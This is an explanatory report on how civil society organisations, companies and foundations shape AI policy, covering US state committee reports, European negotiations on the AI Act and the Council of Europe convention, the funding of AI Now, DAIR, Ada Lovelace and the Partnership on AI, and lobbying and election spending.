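To show that an organisation influenced a policy, a researcher needs the text from before and after the change, and proof that the organisation asked for the change before it was made. The researcher also has to consider who else wanted it. Distinctive wording helps, as with the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act. Notes of the drafters' discussions would be better evidence, but governments seldom publish them. Some influence leaves no trace, because an official who expects a public fight may drop a clause before anyone outside sees it.

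### Whom the American states listened to

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and 18 of those had published reports. The researchers scored how thoroughly each report covered the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education. On government services, the reports earned 83% of the possible points for discussing benefits and 58% for discussing risks. On agriculture, they described benefits but no risks.

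Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the risks in the reports with those in 65 documents from the research literature.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
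| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The ethics organisations' older message, that AI works worse for some people than for others, had clearly reached the states. The organisations' warnings about corporate power appeared much less often, and the existential-risk groups' main fear did not appear at all. The comparison is rough because the research documents were chosen for cataloguing risks, and with only 18 reports, the gaps on power and the environment could be due to chance.

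The committees hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. New Jersey's committee wrote that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Of the 35 outsiders who informed its work, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups, although its report said the state should prioritise underserved communities. Across the states, fewer panels included unions or community groups than included companies and officials.

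The guest lists show who had access to the committees, but not who wrote the conclusions. The companies may not have talked the states into optimism. Economic growth was among the stated aims of 11 of the 18 committees, and a state looking for investment might both invite companies and emphasise the benefits.

### The cost of taking part in Europe

For *Beyond Code*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) contacted 17 civil society organisations that had followed European negotiations on AI. Six agreed to an interview. They had worked on the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, or both. The Council of Europe is a human rights body separate from the EU.

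Interviewees said that the Council of Europe's first AI committee had treated them as participants. The committee that replaced it moved most of the drafting into closed working groups and told them about progress at plenary sessions, often leaving them little time to respond. Interviewees had a similar complaint about the closed final talks on the EU's AI Act.

Much of the useful contact was informal. Some campaigners exchanged WhatsApp messages with parliamentary assistants, but building such relationships took years in Brussels. Online meetings saved travel costs, but participants missed the conversations in the corridor. Organisations needed a lawyer to draft an amendment, and few could afford a full-time technical expert.

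The interviewees saw some value in their work. Two organisations said they had influenced the human rights language in the Council of Europe's process. Another described some consultations as box-ticking but found many decision-makers willing to talk. Six interviews are too few to establish how common these experiences were, and organisations that could not afford to join the negotiations were not on the list.

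*Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports on a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, most of which do not specialise in AI. CIVICUS received 293 responses from its members. Only 17% of respondents, or about 50, said their organisations tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third wanted to, and nearly half did no such advocacy.

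Respondents gave reasons other than money. Forty-five per cent said that those who use AI systems do not disclose when and how they use them, and 38 per cent said that developers do not explain how the systems work. Organisations in Africa and the Middle East also mentioned visas, expensive internet connections and the dominance of English. One organisation working in Afghanistan stayed out of AI advocacy for its own safety.

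Poorly funded groups sometimes succeed. In Brazil, according to CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society*, campaigners won support for a stronger alternative to a bill that had favoured industry. The alternative had not become law when CIVICUS published this, and companies were pressing legislators to weaken it.

### Who pays for the ethics organisations

Foundations provide most of these organisations' money. The AI Now Institute accepts none from companies. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records a grant from Luminate when AI Now was part of New York University. Luminate is a foundation set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife.

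The Ada Lovelace Institute's main funder is the Nuffield Foundation, which promised it £5 million for its first five years. The foundation's income comes from an endowment from the carmaker William Morris, later Lord Nuffield.

DAIR received $800,000 in 2025 for 22 months, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. DAIR's tax filing for the year to June 2025, reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists $7.13 million in revenue, nearly all from donations, and $1.70 million in spending. Spending is a better guide to DAIR's size than revenue, because this was its first active year as a separate charity and it saved most of the money.

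The Partnership on AI is larger and relies more on corporate funding. Its 2024 revenue was $9.02 million, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. The partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) attributes 53% of revenue to companies and 47% to philanthropy.

Several of these organisations share a funder. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to AI Now, DAIR and the Partnership on AI. The money comes from a pool created by ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network.

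### Lobbying, elections and safety money

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, which allows a rough comparison.

| Organisation | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Federal lobbying, 2024 | about $24 million |
| Partnership on AI | All revenue, 2024 | $9.0 million |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, 2024 | about $1.8 million |
| DAIR | All spending, year to June 2025 | $1.7 million |

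Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, but its figure leaves out advertising, research grants and state lobbying. DAIR's figure includes all its expenses, such as salaries and insurance. OpenAI's lobbying spending that year was about the same as DAIR's entire budget.

US tax law forbids charities such as AI Now and DAIR to support candidates, so they cannot compete with AI companies and investors in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, nearly 60 times DAIR's annual spending. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier safety law who was running for Congress. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public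 First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Money lets a company send someone to every meeting for five years, which the European interviewees could not afford. But spending does not guarantee a result. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws despite spending by Microsoft and Meta.

Groups concerned with advanced AI also tend to have more money than the ethics organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. FAR AI, a safety research group, received $31.5 million in grants between 2022 and 2025, according to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles tax filings. Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc* records $2.4 million between 2020 and 2024 for AI for the People, which works on racial justice.

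These figures overstate the gap in political spending, because Epoch AI measures trends in AI and does not campaign for a pause, and technical safety research needs expensive computing. Some of the money is also hard to trace. About 80% of FAR AI's grants came through two charities that manage funds for other donors, whose names do not have to appear in the filings.

Policy fellowships are a more direct route into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has received funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), pays for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. When Politico reported on the programme in 2023, critics objected that a funder worried about extinction was helping to staff the offices that would write AI laws. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Fellows help congressional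 offices that are short of technical staff. But the ethics organisations have no programme of similar size, so an office that wants free expertise is more likely to get it from a network close to the safety groups.

### What company money might change

Critics of company funding expect it to soften an organisation's positions. Their best-known example is the Partnership on AI, which would not back the facial recognition ban that Access Now wanted. The Partnership describes itself as independent and says its community of partners helps it keep to its principles.

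Its funding may matter less here than its membership. A body that needs Amazon and a civil rights group to agree will rarely call for a ban, even if foundations fund it entirely. Separating the two effects would require comparing its positions before and after a change in funding, which nobody seems to have done.

Company money may affect the choice of subject more than the findings. Google's charitable arm funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study of how countries could make their AI rules and technical systems more compatible. Two Microsoft employees sat on the advisory group. The researchers declare no conflicts of interest and say the findings are their own, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But conflicting rules are a serious problem for multinational companies, and a company is less likely to pay for a study of whether the police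 should stop using its products.

### What foundations want

Foundations also choose which questions get studied. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India there is plenty of money for work on guardrails and even red lines. But when researchers suggest that policing or welfare may not need AI at all, she said, "people cut you out".

The American grants are a partial exception to the shortage Verma describes. AI Now, which campaigns to stop data centres, and DAIR, which holds that AI is "not inevitable", have both found funders. MacArthur mentions DAIR's belief in its description of the grant. The shortage may therefore be worse outside the United States.

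Organisations that refuse company money can still be funded by fortunes made in the technology industry. Omidyar's wealth came from eBay, the Packard Foundation's from Hewlett-Packard and the Kapor Foundation's from the software company Lotus. These donors no longer run those businesses, so their interest is weaker than Google's. But if ten foundations pool their grants and then change their priorities, several organisations could lose support at once.

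AI Now replies that its grants generally support its broad goals, are not tied to specific projects and do not dictate its results. DAIR's accounts similarly show that donors had restricted the use of only 17% of its net assets in June 2025. That leaves the institute free to choose its projects this year, though it will still have to raise money later.

### Speaking for people who did not choose them

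These organisations often say that the people AI harms should have a say in the rules, but few of those people helped choose the organisations' leaders. In 2025, DAIR had a three-person board that included Timnit Gebru, who may appoint up to four directors. The board cannot remove that right without her consent. It is easy to see why she would want this protection after her departure from Google. But unlike a trade union, DAIR has no members who could vote its leaders out.

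DAIR aims to root its research in "the lived experiences of communities", and it spent more than a quarter of its budget outside the United States, most of all in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute convened about 50 members of the public in Britain to hear evidence on biometric technology and make recommendations. Humanity AI is giving $3 million to a project led by Data & Society that will hold community discussions in libraries across the United States. In Brussels, larger organisations connect policymakers with smaller groups, such as those with experience of migration.

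Nobody elected the companies' lobbyists either, though lobbyists do not usually claim to speak for the people their products harm.

How much this matters depends on what an organisation claims. Buolamwini and Gebru needed nobody's permission to publish the error rates in *Gender Shades*, because anyone could repeat the test. But an expert cannot say on residents' behalf whether their neighbourhood would accept police facial recognition in return for a strict warrant rule. AI Now came close to this difficulty when it called for a national moratorium on data centres, a call that the community groups behind its guide had not reviewed.
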